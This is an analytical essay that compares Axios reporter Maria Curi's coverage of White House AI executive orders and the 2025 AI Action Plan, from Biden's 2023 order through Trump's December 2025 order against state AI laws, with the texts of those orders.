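# Maria Curi's Axios reporting on White House AI orders, 2023 to 2026

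## Who Maria Curi is and how she reported Biden's 2023 AI order

Maria Curi is a technology policy reporter at Axios, a US news company that publishes short, bulleted stories, many of them in email newsletters. According to her staff biography, Axios' *Maria Curi*, she covers how regulators and the tech industry approach AI in the United States and abroad. She has followed presidential action on AI since 2023, from President Biden's October executive order through the orders and plans of President Trump's second term. A familiar account of those years is that Washington moved from safety to competitiveness, or from guarding against harm by AI to beating other countries at building it. Curi wrote about these actions while they were new, so reading her stories beside the documents is a fair way to test that account.

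Axios hired Curi in February 2023 to write for a tech policy newsletter (Roush, 2023, *Axios hires Curi to cover tech policy*). She came from Bloomberg Law, a legal news service, where she had covered cybersecurity and telecoms since 2021. Before that she reported on trade policy for Inside U.S. Trade. She therefore came to AI from covering regulation, and her stories tend to be about agencies, deadlines and bills more than about the technology.

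She shares the beat with Ashley Gold, a senior tech policy reporter (Axios, *Ashley Gold*). In September 2025 the two launched a weekly newsletter on governments and AI. *Axios AI+ Government* (Gold and Curi, 2025) introduced it as a guide to how lawmakers and regulators shape and use the technology. They were still reporting together in June 2026, when Axios (2026) credited both with the news that the White House was negotiating a bill to override state AI laws. Their partnership makes it hard to tell who reported what, but newsletter items often credit one of them by first name ("Maria reports"). Only stories with that kind of credit count as Curi's below.

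### The Axios labels

Curi writes news, not opinion. Axios chief executive Jim VandeHei explained in *Jim VandeHei* (2025) that the company has no opinion section and asks its staff to keep their political leanings private. Axios' earlier policy statement, *Our promises to you* (2021), contains the same rule but also promises items that "inform, analyze and explain". Axios reporters may therefore include analysis, which usually follows one of the bold labels that break up the text.

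Axios HQ, a sister business that sells writing software, defines these labels in *Axioms cut read time and boost comprehension*. "Why it matters" gives the context a reader needs to see how the news affects them. "Between the lines" introduces analysis, "Yes, but" a qualification or counterpoint, and "The bottom line" a clear closing point. Two reporters could list the same provisions of an order and disagree about why it matters, so the passages under these labels are the best place to look for Curi's framing. But other people also shape those passages. Editors work on the newsletters, VandeHei describes a training course in the format for every new writer, and a passage sometimes only repeats what an official said.

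### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. In *Executive Orders*, a primer for Congress's research service, Richards (2021) explains that no statute gives presidents a general power to issue such orders, although lawyers widely accept that they have it. An order has legal force only if it uses power the president already has under Article II of the Constitution or a law in which Congress delegated it. A president can tell the Commerce Department to write guidance, but usually needs an existing statute to put a duty on a private company. Courts can review whether an order stays within the president's powers, Congress can nullify an order that uses delegated power, and a later president can generally revoke any order.

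Preemption, the doctrine that federal law can displace state law, comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023). Congress can preempt state law expressly, in the text of a statute, or by implication. Implied preemption occurs when federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave no room for state rules, when nobody could obey both sets of rules, or when a state law obstructs a federal aim. Courts treat the purpose of Congress as the main test in all these cases. A president therefore cannot remove state AI laws just by telling agencies to oppose them. Preemption plays no part in Curi's 2023 story, but it becomes central to her reporting two years later.

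### The story of 30 October 2023

Curi and Gold's story appeared hours before Biden signed the order. The website version is Axios' *Biden's "aggressive" AI order will make firms share some test data* (2023). That day's AI+ newsletter, Axios (2023), led with a slightly shorter version and credited both reporters. They worked from officials' remarks and a fact sheet, the White House's *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the White House had already made some of the simplifications in their story. The Federal Register published the full 36-page text two days later as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

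Curi and Gold lead with the requirement that companies building the most powerful AI systems share test information with the government. Under "Why it matters", the newsletter version only repeats the fact sheet's claim that the order will push companies and agencies toward responsible AI. The website version adds the reporters' own comment that companies usually keep such information private and that the "secretive industry" might not welcome a step toward transparency. The strongest claim about safety comes from Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, who claimed that no government had ever done more on AI safety, security and trust. The word "aggressive" in the headline also comes from Reed's statement.

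The story then says that a company whose model poses serious risks to public health and safety, the economy or national security must notify the government when it trains the model. The company must also share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm, before it makes the model public. The order itself sets no pre-release deadline for sharing those results. Section 4.2 tells the Commerce Department to require information "on an ongoing basis" about training work and its security, who holds the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and how they protect them, and red-team results. The fact sheet had described safety before release as a hoped-for result of these measures, which the story turned into a deadline for sharing test results.

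Section 4.2 also does not instruct anyone to run a test. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, had written its testing guidance, companies were to report any red-team testing they had already done on certain dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and models that copy themselves. Biden's order required reports, but a reader of the story would think that a model had to pass a test before its public release.

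For legal force, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct domestic industry for national security. The order needed this delegated power to apply to private companies, and it took the government beyond the voluntary commitments AI firms had already made. An official told Axios that the White House had not previewed this use of the Act for industry and that the companies' reaction remained to be seen. Neither point is in the fact sheet, so they are probably the most useful part of the story for anyone who had already read it.

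Curi and Gold then report that the duty would cover only future models above "a specific compute power threshold", and that no existing tool would face restrictions. They do not give the number. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies, and Biden's order set it at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Henshall (2023), in *Why Biden’s AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far*, an article in Time, reported that no model had yet used that much. The research group Epoch estimated that GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had used about a fifth of it. Epoch also found that training computation was doubling every six months, and at that pace a fivefold rise takes about 14 months. The official was right that the duty would cover only future models, but this was because the threshold was so high, since the text contains no exemption for older ones. The order also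 let the Commerce Department change the threshold.

Several related provisions are missing from the story:

- Models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, had a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations.
- Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where they were and how powerful. The cutoff was 10²⁰ operations a second, enough in theory to reach the main threshold in under twelve days.
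- The Commerce Department had to propose rules under which US cloud companies would report foreign customers who train large models.

The story also shortens the definition of a covered model. The order covers "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model meets the definition even if its developer adds safeguards. The order's examples of dangerous tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The Axios story doesn't mention the last example, which is the closest the definition comes to the fears of AI safety researchers.

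Curi and Gold write that the administration was acting on deepfakes "ahead of the 2024 elections" by having the Commerce Department develop guidance on watermarking, which means embedding a hard-to-remove signal in AI output to show where it came from. Agencies would then use the tools on their own communications. But the deadlines in section 4.5 ran past the election. The department had 240 days, until late June 2024, to write a report, and another 180 days, until late December, to turn it into guidance. Instructions to agencies could follow 180 days after that. Officials could have moved faster, but they did not have to finish before the vote. Section 4.5 also did not require private companies to watermark anything.

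The rest of the story is a numbered list. The privacy item covers support for privacy tools and stricter guidance on the personal data that agencies buy from brokers. The civil rights item covers guidance for landlords, benefits programs and federal contractors, training for investigators of discrimination, and best practices for AI in sentencing and policing. The third item, innovation and competition, covers help for small developers, encouragement for the Federal Trade Commission to promote competition, and easier visas for skilled immigrants. The Commission is encouraged rather than instructed because the order's definition of "agency" excludes independent regulators. Curi and Gold write that the government "will" modernize visa criteria and interviews, which is firmer than the order's text. Section 5.1 tells officials to speed up visa processing, but it asks the State Department only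 to "consider" several of the larger changes.

The story ends, under "Yes, but", with the administration conceding that executive orders cannot replace legislation and calling on Congress to pass an AI safety law. Curi and Gold cover four of the fact sheet's eight headings. They leave out workers, patients and students, cooperation abroad, and most of the government's use of AI. They also omit the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which the White House listed among its main safety measures. The selection favors topics that would interest technology companies and their lobbyists, who were the audience of the policy newsletter Curi and Gold wrote for.

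The fact sheet opens with the aim that America should lead in AI, and the order makes innovation and competition the second of its eight principles, after safety. Curi and Gold listed competitiveness last.

### The first complaints

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, criticized the order, warning that a "knee-jerk reaction to wrap AI in red tape" could stall American innovation and help China, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued more narrowly that the administration looked ready to turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI".

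The order's text gives NetChoice little support. It required only reports from the biggest developers, and no model had yet crossed the main threshold. Thierer had the better case, because Section 4.3 told officials to work NIST's voluntary AI risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, and then to take steps to mandate all or part of those guidelines by regulation. Curi and Gold did not mention that provision.

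Others thought the order did too little. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, told Henshall it was "totally unclear" what would happen if a company reported that its model had failed a test. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, expected the government to block such a model or even order its deletion. Charles Blanchard, a former general counsel of the Air Force, doubted that the law allowed this, and considered even compulsory disclosure a "very aggressive" use of the Defense Production Act. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security called computing power a "crude proxy" for what a model can do, and Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists said companies might try to get the same performance with less computation to stay under the threshold.

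Toner's complaint is strongest against section 4.2, which doesn't say what happens after a bad result. Ryan Heath made the same point in a 1 November explainer, Axios' *What's in Biden's AI executive order — and what's not*. He also gave the threshold as a number, noted that the order created no licenses for advanced models and no duty to disclose training data, and warned that a later administration could reverse it. Heath, not Curi, called the order "more carrot than stick".

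Some reactions were positive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, welcomed the emphasis on testing. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the order a good step and asked for legislation, which Toner also saw as the remaining work.

### Following the deadlines in 2024

Over the next year Curi and Gold covered the order largely by tracking its deadlines. On 11 January Axios (2024) reported that it placed 150 requirements on federal agencies, by a Stanford count; the next day's AI+ newsletter, Axios (2024), credited the story to Gold and a misspelled "Marie Curi". They wrote that the agencies were already short of staff and money. NIST had the heaviest load and a maintenance backlog of nearly $900 million. Two senators were seeking $10 million for its new AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. A lobbyist for the trade group TechNet called the sum inadequate and wanted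 more spending, in part to outpace China. The lobbyist was thus citing competition with China as a reason to fund safety work, which doesn't fit accounts that treat the two as conflicting goals.

This was the most independent of the implementation stories and included views from Congress, industry and research groups. Much of the later coverage relayed White House announcements. On 29 January, Gold, writing alone in Axios (2024), reported that agencies had finished all their 90-day tasks and had used the Defense Production Act to compel safety reports. Under "Between the lines", she cautioned that little was known about the substance of what the agencies were producing.

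Curi's lead item of 27 March in Axios (2024) sorted the coming deadlines into jobs, equity, copyright and research, the topics Congress cared about. Under "Why it matters", she wrote that federal AI regulation was "mostly moving forward through executive-branch action". This fairly described a slow Congress, but "regulation" is a strong word for an item that mainly covers studies, guidance and recommendations. On 29 May she and Gold reported in Axios (2024) that 24 agencies had appointed chief AI officers, and they interviewed several. In a companion piece, Jules Polonetsky, who runs the Future of Privacy Forum, told Curi that without real power such officers "can just be for show".

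In July an item in Axios (2024) predicted that a Trump administration would have "a much harder time repealing" the order if agencies finished most of its tasks first. This confused the order with the work done under it. Finished reports and new hires may outlast an order, but they do not stop a president from revoking it. Trump revoked this one on his first day back in office, according to Axios (2025). By the order's first anniversary, the White House (2024) reported more than one hundred completed actions, all on schedule. Gold's question about substance applies here too, because the figure measures only whether the work was done on time.

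Curi also cited competitiveness in her "Why it matters" lines well before Trump's return. On 6 February 2024, in Axios (2024), she wrote that AI regulation mattered because of its lasting effect on the industry and the country's "global competitiveness". A story on the order's pilot program to give researchers computing power, which Axios also credited to her, said the program could boost competition and help smaller businesses. She did not give catastrophic harm from AI as the reason in any of her "Why it matters" lines from these months. Yet when Gold and Curi introduced AI+ Government in September 2025, they summed up the earlier period as "the Biden administration's focus on AI safety" and described competition with China as the backdrop to many current debates. That summary fits the order's title and reporting rules better than it fits most of what Curi wrote about the order in 2024.

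## Trump's revocation of the order and the July 2025 AI Action Plan

Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He used Executive Order 14148, which cancelled many of Biden's orders together, according to the law firm King & Spalding's briefing *Trump administration early executive orders signal shift in AI policy*. Three days later he told his advisers to write a new policy, and on 23 July the White House published it as the AI Action Plan. Axios said most plainly in its stories from these six months that Washington had given up safety for competitiveness.

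It is hard to tell how many of these stories Curi wrote. Gold and Curi (2025) wrote in *AI+ Government* that "we've scooped key news about the Trump administration's approach to AI". That July, Axios (2025) listed both as contacts for tips in its subscriber newsletter on policy. But Axios' general AI newsletter named no reporter when it reprinted two of the main stories. Of the stories discussed below, only one, about lobbying, credits Curi by name.

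### The revocation

On 21 January Axios reported that Trump had revoked the order without offering a new approach. Agencies had already carried out much of it, and it was unclear what Trump would have them do with the resulting research and guidance. Axios also noted that Trump had pursued similar policies in two AI orders during his first term, so he could build on Biden's order.

Companies were already trying to shape the replacement. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which speaks for smaller AI companies in Washington, objected to the compute threshold in Biden's order. It wanted rules about harmful uses instead, arguing that rules based on computing power would make it hard for small companies to compete with large platforms. No model had reached the threshold when Biden signed the order, so the objection was weak then, but it was a fairer worry about later years.

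Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, wrote to Trump and congressional leaders that the most advanced models should be tested. Alondra Nelson, who helped write Biden's order, said the repeal would leave Americans exposed to AI's harms. She called a politically motivated repeal with no thoughtful replacement "self-defeating for our country and dangerous for our people and the world".

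The next day, Curi reported in Axios (2025) that tech companies had spent $85.6 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $68 million the year before. OpenAI's spending had risen from $260,000 to $1.7 million. She wrote that a Republican majority focused on deregulation was drowning out complaints about harm from social media, and that debates over platforms' legal liability were giving way to debates over "how to win the global tech race". She did not mention AI safety. She listed a desire to outcompete China among the reasons AI had dominated the lobbying agenda in 2024, when Biden was still president.

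### The order of 23 January

Executive Order 14179 declares a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Axios presented it as a push for competitiveness and a departure from a Biden order "that focused on regulating the technology". That description overstates how much Biden's order regulated, since most of it consisted of instructions to agencies.

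The new order was short and mainly set up further work. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and other White House advisers had 180 days to submit an action plan to the president, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). That put the deadline at 22 July. Officials also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind only actions that conflicted with the new policy, although Axios wrote that officials would "review and freeze any policies" from Biden's order. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memos on how agencies use and buy AI.

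Trump justified this by claiming that existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation". The order did not name any of them, as the Associated Press noted in *Trump signs executive order on developing artificial intelligence free from ideological bias* (Manila Bulletin, 2025).

Axios closed its story with a "thought bubble", its label for its reporters' own comments. Much of Biden's order was already in place, but developers of the most advanced models no longer had to share safety test results with the government. Trump had offered no alternative, and his order only directed a study of how to advance innovation. Axios' *AI+* (2025) reprinted the comment the next morning.

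The end of the duty to share test results was the one concrete loss that anyone at Axios identified in January, and specialists could miss it. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, judged in *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* that the repeal itself had "little substantive impact" because agencies had essentially finished the order's tasks. That is fair for finished reports and guidance, but the duty to share test results was ongoing, so it ended with the order. CFR also noted that Trump had left open the future of the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that worked with companies on the risks of new models.

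By March, OpenAI's policy chief was describing a "definite pivot" in mood and suggesting that the biggest risk might be missing out on the opportunity, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). In a memo to the White House, the company asked for preemption of state AI laws, freedom to train on copyrighted material and investment in infrastructure. But it also wanted voluntary model testing at a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute.

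### The first hundred days

On 29 April, Axios reviewed Trump's first 100 days and found that AI had changed more than any other area of tech policy. It wrote that the days of putting safety and human rights first were "long gone" and that the focus was now "squarely on accelerating innovation, cutting red tape and beating China".

Its evidence included both political rhetoric and the administration's actions. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in February that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", and Republicans in Congress were starting over on AI with what Axios called an "innovation-at-all-costs attitude". The administration had scrapped Biden's AI orders, and DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had "gutted" NIST, especially its AI Safety Institute and the office that handles semiconductor funding. DOGE had also effectively shut down the Consumer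 Financial Protection Bureau, which had been monitoring how financial companies use AI on customers.

The cuts are better evidence than the speech, because an agency that has lost its staff cannot test models, whatever its instructions. But they fit only half of the story that the administration put competitiveness ahead of safety. The same article reported that the National Science Foundation had halted and cut research grants, which an administration that cared only about beating China would have had good reason to leave alone. The article concluded that the cuts called America's future leadership in science and technology into question.

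"All but dead" was also too strong, given the article's own evidence. Congress had passed a bill against AI deepfakes, backed by Melania Trump, and it was on its way to the president. According to the article, the Senate's closed-door meetings on AI under Biden "didn't amount to much", which suggests that AI safety had produced more discussion than legislation even when it was in favor.

### The plan before and after publication

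On 7 July, Axios' *What we're watching this month in tech policy* (2025) predicted that the plan was "sure to swerve away" from Biden's focus on government-assisted testing, consumer safety and preventing harm. Ten days later, Axios reported that two people briefed by officials had described a 20-page document that was "largely about messaging a hands-off, pro-growth approach to AI". It would contain requests for information, guidance documents and goals for Trump's second term, and would probably say little about copyright or model transparency. Three executive orders were also in preparation, on infrastructure, exports and "woke" AI. White House spokesperson Victoria LaCivita replied that the plan would be "strong, specific, and actionable" and would go beyond the details in the story.

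Much of this was accurate. Trump signed all three orders on 23 July, and the plan did not mention copyright. The length was off. Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, counted 28 pages, although other outlets counted 23 or 24. Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025) reported more than 90 federal actions. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett's *July 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025) summarized the plan's three pillars as accelerating innovation, building infrastructure and asserting global leadership.

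The description of the plan as "largely about messaging" is harder to defend. A typical action in the plan names a lead agency and a task, so LaCivita had a point. The sources were right in a narrower sense, because the actions were recommendations and many needed further decisions or money. Axios still repeated the line about messaging once it had the document, in *White House releases AI action plan* (2025). Under "Why it matters", the article said the plan gave industry "the green light to move as rapidly as it wants" so that America could compete with other countries.

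The story covered exports, data centers, open-source models, job training and the plan's attempt to discourage state AI laws through federal funding. It left out the plan's least permissive parts, including a section on interpretability, the study of why a model produces a particular output. In the text, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), officials wrote that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood", which makes their behavior hard to predict. They proposed a program on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

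Another section of the plan covers evaluations, which test how well and how reliably a model performs. Federal agencies would get guidelines for running their own, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation would fund secure sites for testing AI systems, and researchers and officials would meet at least twice a year to compare methods. The plan gave much of this work to CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, which Axios had described in April as gutted. According to the law firm O'Melveny, CAISI would also assess American and foreign systems for their potential to help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. AGORA also lists biosecurity measures among the plan's priorities.

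The 7 July prediction was therefore wrong about government-assisted testing but closer on consumer safety. The plan called for a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework.

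A second story, Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about*, said that most of the plan focused on innovation "rather than addressing concerns such as model safety", the environment, concentration of wealth and job loss. The story was wrong about job loss. The plan addresses it, whether adequately or not, with money for retraining workers displaced by AI and a research hub at the Labor Department to study the effect on jobs.

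### How much changed between the two presidents

Others shared Axios's framing. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan*, wrote that the plan deepened a split with Biden's "focus on AI safety", and Jones (2025), in *Left-leaning Third Way maps counter plan to Trump's AI agenda*, described Biden's policies as "safety-first directives". These phrases leave out the competition policy in Biden's order, which promoted small developers and easier visas for skilled immigrants. Biden's policy was more competitive on immigration, where Trump's plan did less. Mark Muro, a contributor to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), called the plan's failure to attract more foreign students and scholars "a huge gap".

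Other parts of Biden's program survived. The plan kept the pilot program that gives researchers computing power, and it proposed a formal council of the chief AI officers, whose jobs had looked doubtful to Axios in January. In his last days in office, Biden had ordered faster construction of data centers on federal land. Trump rescinded that order on 23 July and signed another with much the same aim, as Axios' *Trump signs executive orders on AI exports and data centers* (2025) pointed out.

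Biden's AI diffusion rule had created a worldwide export licensing system to stop China from getting advanced American technology through third countries. Trump scrapped it in May, and his July order offered federal loans and other financing to companies that sell complete American AI systems abroad. Both presidents were competing with China, but Biden did so by withholding technology, while Trump tried to make other countries depend on American systems.

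The stated reasons for safety work changed. Biden's order treated it as protection for the public. Under the plan, officials wanted to understand AI models so that the military could rely on them, and to test American models because the risks found there were "likely to be a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess". National security risks stayed on the agenda, while discrimination and misinformation largely dropped off it. Biden had also required the largest developers to report to the government, whereas the plan mostly gave work to agencies. On the Paul, Weiss podcast *Unpacking America's AI Action Plan*, the lawyer Katherine Forrest acknowledged some continuity but called the philosophical divide "really real", because the new administration was much more skeptical of government intervention.

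That skepticism did not last. By May 2026 Nusca (2026) was reporting in Fortune that Trump's team was about to adopt many Biden-era policies.

### The order on "woke" AI

One of the orders of 23 July is hard to place on either side of the supposed shift. It allowed federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under the definitions, which Axios (2025) quoted at length, a truth-seeking model puts historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first and acknowledges uncertainty. A neutral model does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gave the budget office 120 days to write guidance and allowed exceptions for national security.

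Sacks, who designed the order with fellow White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, told reporters that the government would put the standard into its contracts. He said "really DEI is the main one" of the ideologies at issue. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could turn into a weapon. It added that Supreme Court rulings bar the government from using its spending to control what contractors say outside the contract.

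In an unusually blunt "Why it matters", Axios warned that companies would have to weigh content decisions against "the whims of the Trump administration". The objection is sound, because an administration that wanted to free AI companies from official interference was setting conditions on what their products could say. Sorelle Friedler, in the Brookings collection, called this "remarkably heavy-handed" in a document mostly about removing regulation. Axios also noted a reason to doubt how strictly officials would apply the order. The Defense Department had just awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose content policies differ widely.

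### The administration's case and the replies

The administration mainly objected to what Biden's order might have led to. Officials wrote in the plan that it had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The word "foreshadowed" implies that the burden had not yet arrived. Sacks made the positive case, saying, "We've got to let the private sector cook." The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* took this to mean that American firms should be free to out-innovate the competition. Trump separately claimed that Biden's export restrictions had driven even friendly countries "into the arms of China".

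Business groups mostly supported the plan. The US Chamber of Commerce told Andrews that it was "forward-thinking" and would help with conflicting state laws, slow permits and energy costs. The Business Software Alliance praised it partly for keeping NIST and CAISI involved in setting standards, so at least some of the industry saw the testing provisions as a benefit. Peter Stockburger, a lawyer at Dentons, doubted that lighter federal rules would speed up adoption, because the plan's approach to the states created new uncertainty.

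Critics replied that AI was already causing harm. In *Trump's AI Action Plan Misses the Mark* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center accused the administration of ignoring well-documented damage to people and the environment. Consumer Reports warned that the review of Federal Trade Commission cases could give developers "free rein" to make harmful products such as sexually explicit deepfakes and voice clones. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology welcomed the support for evaluations, security and open models, but did not think it outweighed the pressure on states and the attempt to police the truthfulness of AI.

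Several of the Brookings contributors doubted that the government could carry out its own plan. Raj Korpan noted that the plan relied on the National Science Foundation for research and testing after the administration had canceled more than 1,600 of its grants. Stephanie Pell questioned whether agencies could recruit leading AI researchers after mass dismissals. Ivan Lopez liked the section on evaluations but thought it would matter only if hospitals acted on the results, and the plan also urged them to adopt a "try-first" culture. These doubts are more damaging than the charge that the plan ignored safety, because they matter even to readers who support everything in the plan.

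In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told Gold that his office would soon ask businesses and the public which federal rules were holding AI back. Gold and Curi described this as the plan's first action against red tape. It was a modest step, and the July sources had led Axios to expect such a request for information. Kratsios also applauded a new Federal Trade Commission inquiry into chatbots, saying "we should see more of" such work, and called the protection of children one of the most bipartisan topics in technology. The item ended with the states passing more rules of their own, a problem the White House could not solve by cutting federal ones.

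## The December 2025 order against state AI laws

Before Trump turned to an executive order, the White House and its allies tried to stop state AI laws through Congress. In the summer of 2025, the Senate voted 99-1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from the budget bill. Weeks later, the AI Action Plan targeted the same laws through federal funding. It directed the budget office to ensure that agencies considered a state's "AI regulatory climate" when awarding discretionary AI funds, and limited funding where a state's rules might make the money less effective. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that this revived parts of the moratorium. The funding provision was much weaker than a moratorium, though, because a state could keep its law and do without the grant.

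In November, Republicans in Congress looked for a way to add a similar provision to the annual defense policy bill, their last chance before the end of the year. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the language should leave states "some role" while recognizing the importance of interstate commerce. Congress left the provision out in December, despite heavy pressure from Trump and the tech industry.

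### The leaked draft

While that effort was still under way, Axios obtained a draft order called "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". Its 19 November story, *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws*, went through the draft agency by agency. Axios called the draft "a sharp escalation" in the administration's bid to centralize and accelerate AI policy, but warned that the text was in flux and that an order would have "far less teeth than legislation".

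Axios also expected the draft to divide Republicans in Congress, some of whom wanted to protect their states' internet grants. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had already criticized preemption as a bailout for Big Tech, as had Mike Davis, a conservative activist aligned with the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

Axios's "bottom line" was that "the White House can't preempt state-level regulation — that's Congress' job." It could only direct agencies, pressure lawmakers and encourage lawsuits. This is right about the president but a little too simple about agencies, which can sometimes preempt state law by regulation if Congress has given them the power. Two of the draft's provisions depended on finding such a power.

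### The order's tools

Trump signed the order on 11 December. The official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), makes the plainest case for competitiveness of any order so far: "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." It also complains that states are making companies build ideological bias into their models. The only law it singles out is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination". Jon Bateman (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, noted that all the order's measures against state laws would need the courts' cooperation.

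**Lawsuits.** The order gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. It suggests arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. The first argument relies on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that bars states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses and, in theory, from burdening interstate commerce far more than the local benefits justify. In *President Trump's Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn expected both versions of this argument to fail. It found no sign that the main state AI laws discriminate against out-of-state companies, and in 2023 the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument about burdens in a case brought by pork producers. The firm also knew of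 no federal law likely to preempt the Colorado or California statutes.

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, it had to name laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The evaluation would not cancel any law, but the broadband conditions and the communications regulator's task both depended on it.

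**Grant conditions.** By the same date, the department had to set conditions on money left in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet access. States on the list would lose their "non-deployment" funds, meaning money for purposes other than building networks, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state with an offending law might still qualify by agreeing not to enforce it while it received the money. Gibson Dunn put the broadband money at about $20 billion across all states, which it thought was too little to persuade many of them, especially California. It added that agencies must follow the criteria Congress sets for spending, which often don't allow them to consider a state's AI policy.

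The order directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The FCC can preempt state laws only in areas it has authority to regulate. It mainly regulates telecommunications, and Gibson Dunn concluded that AI services usually fall outside its authority.

The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. Under this theory, if Colorado's law makes a company adjust a hiring tool's recommendations to avoid discrimination, the adjusted recommendations are supposedly less truthful, and offering them to customers is deceptive. A policy statement lacks the force of a regulation, so it cannot preempt state law, but companies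 could still learn from it whom the FTC might pursue.

David Sacks and the White House science adviser were to draft a recommendation to Congress for a federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. This was the only tool in the order that could lead to broad preemption, but Congress, which had twice refused preemption that year, would have to pass it.

Axios had reported in November that Sacks was involved in most of the agency work. This was still true of the signed text, which gives him a role in every tool except the broadband notice.

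### What changed before Trump signed

The most important change, according to Gibson Dunn, was a set of exemptions missing from the leaked draft. The order bars the proposal to Congress from seeking to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, on most aspects of computing and data center infrastructure, or on a state's own use of AI. The firm attributed the exemptions to pressure from Republican-controlled states such as Florida. But they cover only the proposal to Congress, so the text does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

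Axios reported in November that the FCC would have 90 days to act, but under the signed order the 90 days also start only when the Commerce Department publishes its list. Either the White House changed the deadline or Axios left out this condition. The difference became important later because a delay at Commerce would also delay the FCC.

### The stories of 11 and 12 December

Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* opens by reporting that Trump had signed an order "to override state AI laws". Under "Why it matters", Axios wrote that Trump and Sacks were moving "aggressively in favor of industry". The race with China appears only in a quotation from Trump, who said there was "only going to be one winner". Axios thus presented the order mainly as a conflict between industry and the states, and left the competitiveness argument to Trump. This was reasonable, since the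 tech industry had lobbied hard for preemption, although the order also claims that a patchwork of laws hurts start-ups most.

The story ran again the next morning as the lead item in Gold and Curi's newsletter. That version says Bannon sent his comment to "Ashley", so Gold did at least some of the reporting. The only item credited to Curi in that issue is about a Democrat asking companies how much AI had contributed to their layoffs.

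Bannon said Sacks had "face-planted twice" trying to get "AI Amnesty" through Congress and now "completely misleads the President on preemption". Populist Republicans had pitched two drafts of their own to the White House that week, which Axios called a failed bid. They lost the argument over the order as a whole, but the exemption for child safety was close to what many of them had asked for, and neither this story nor the next day's mentions it.

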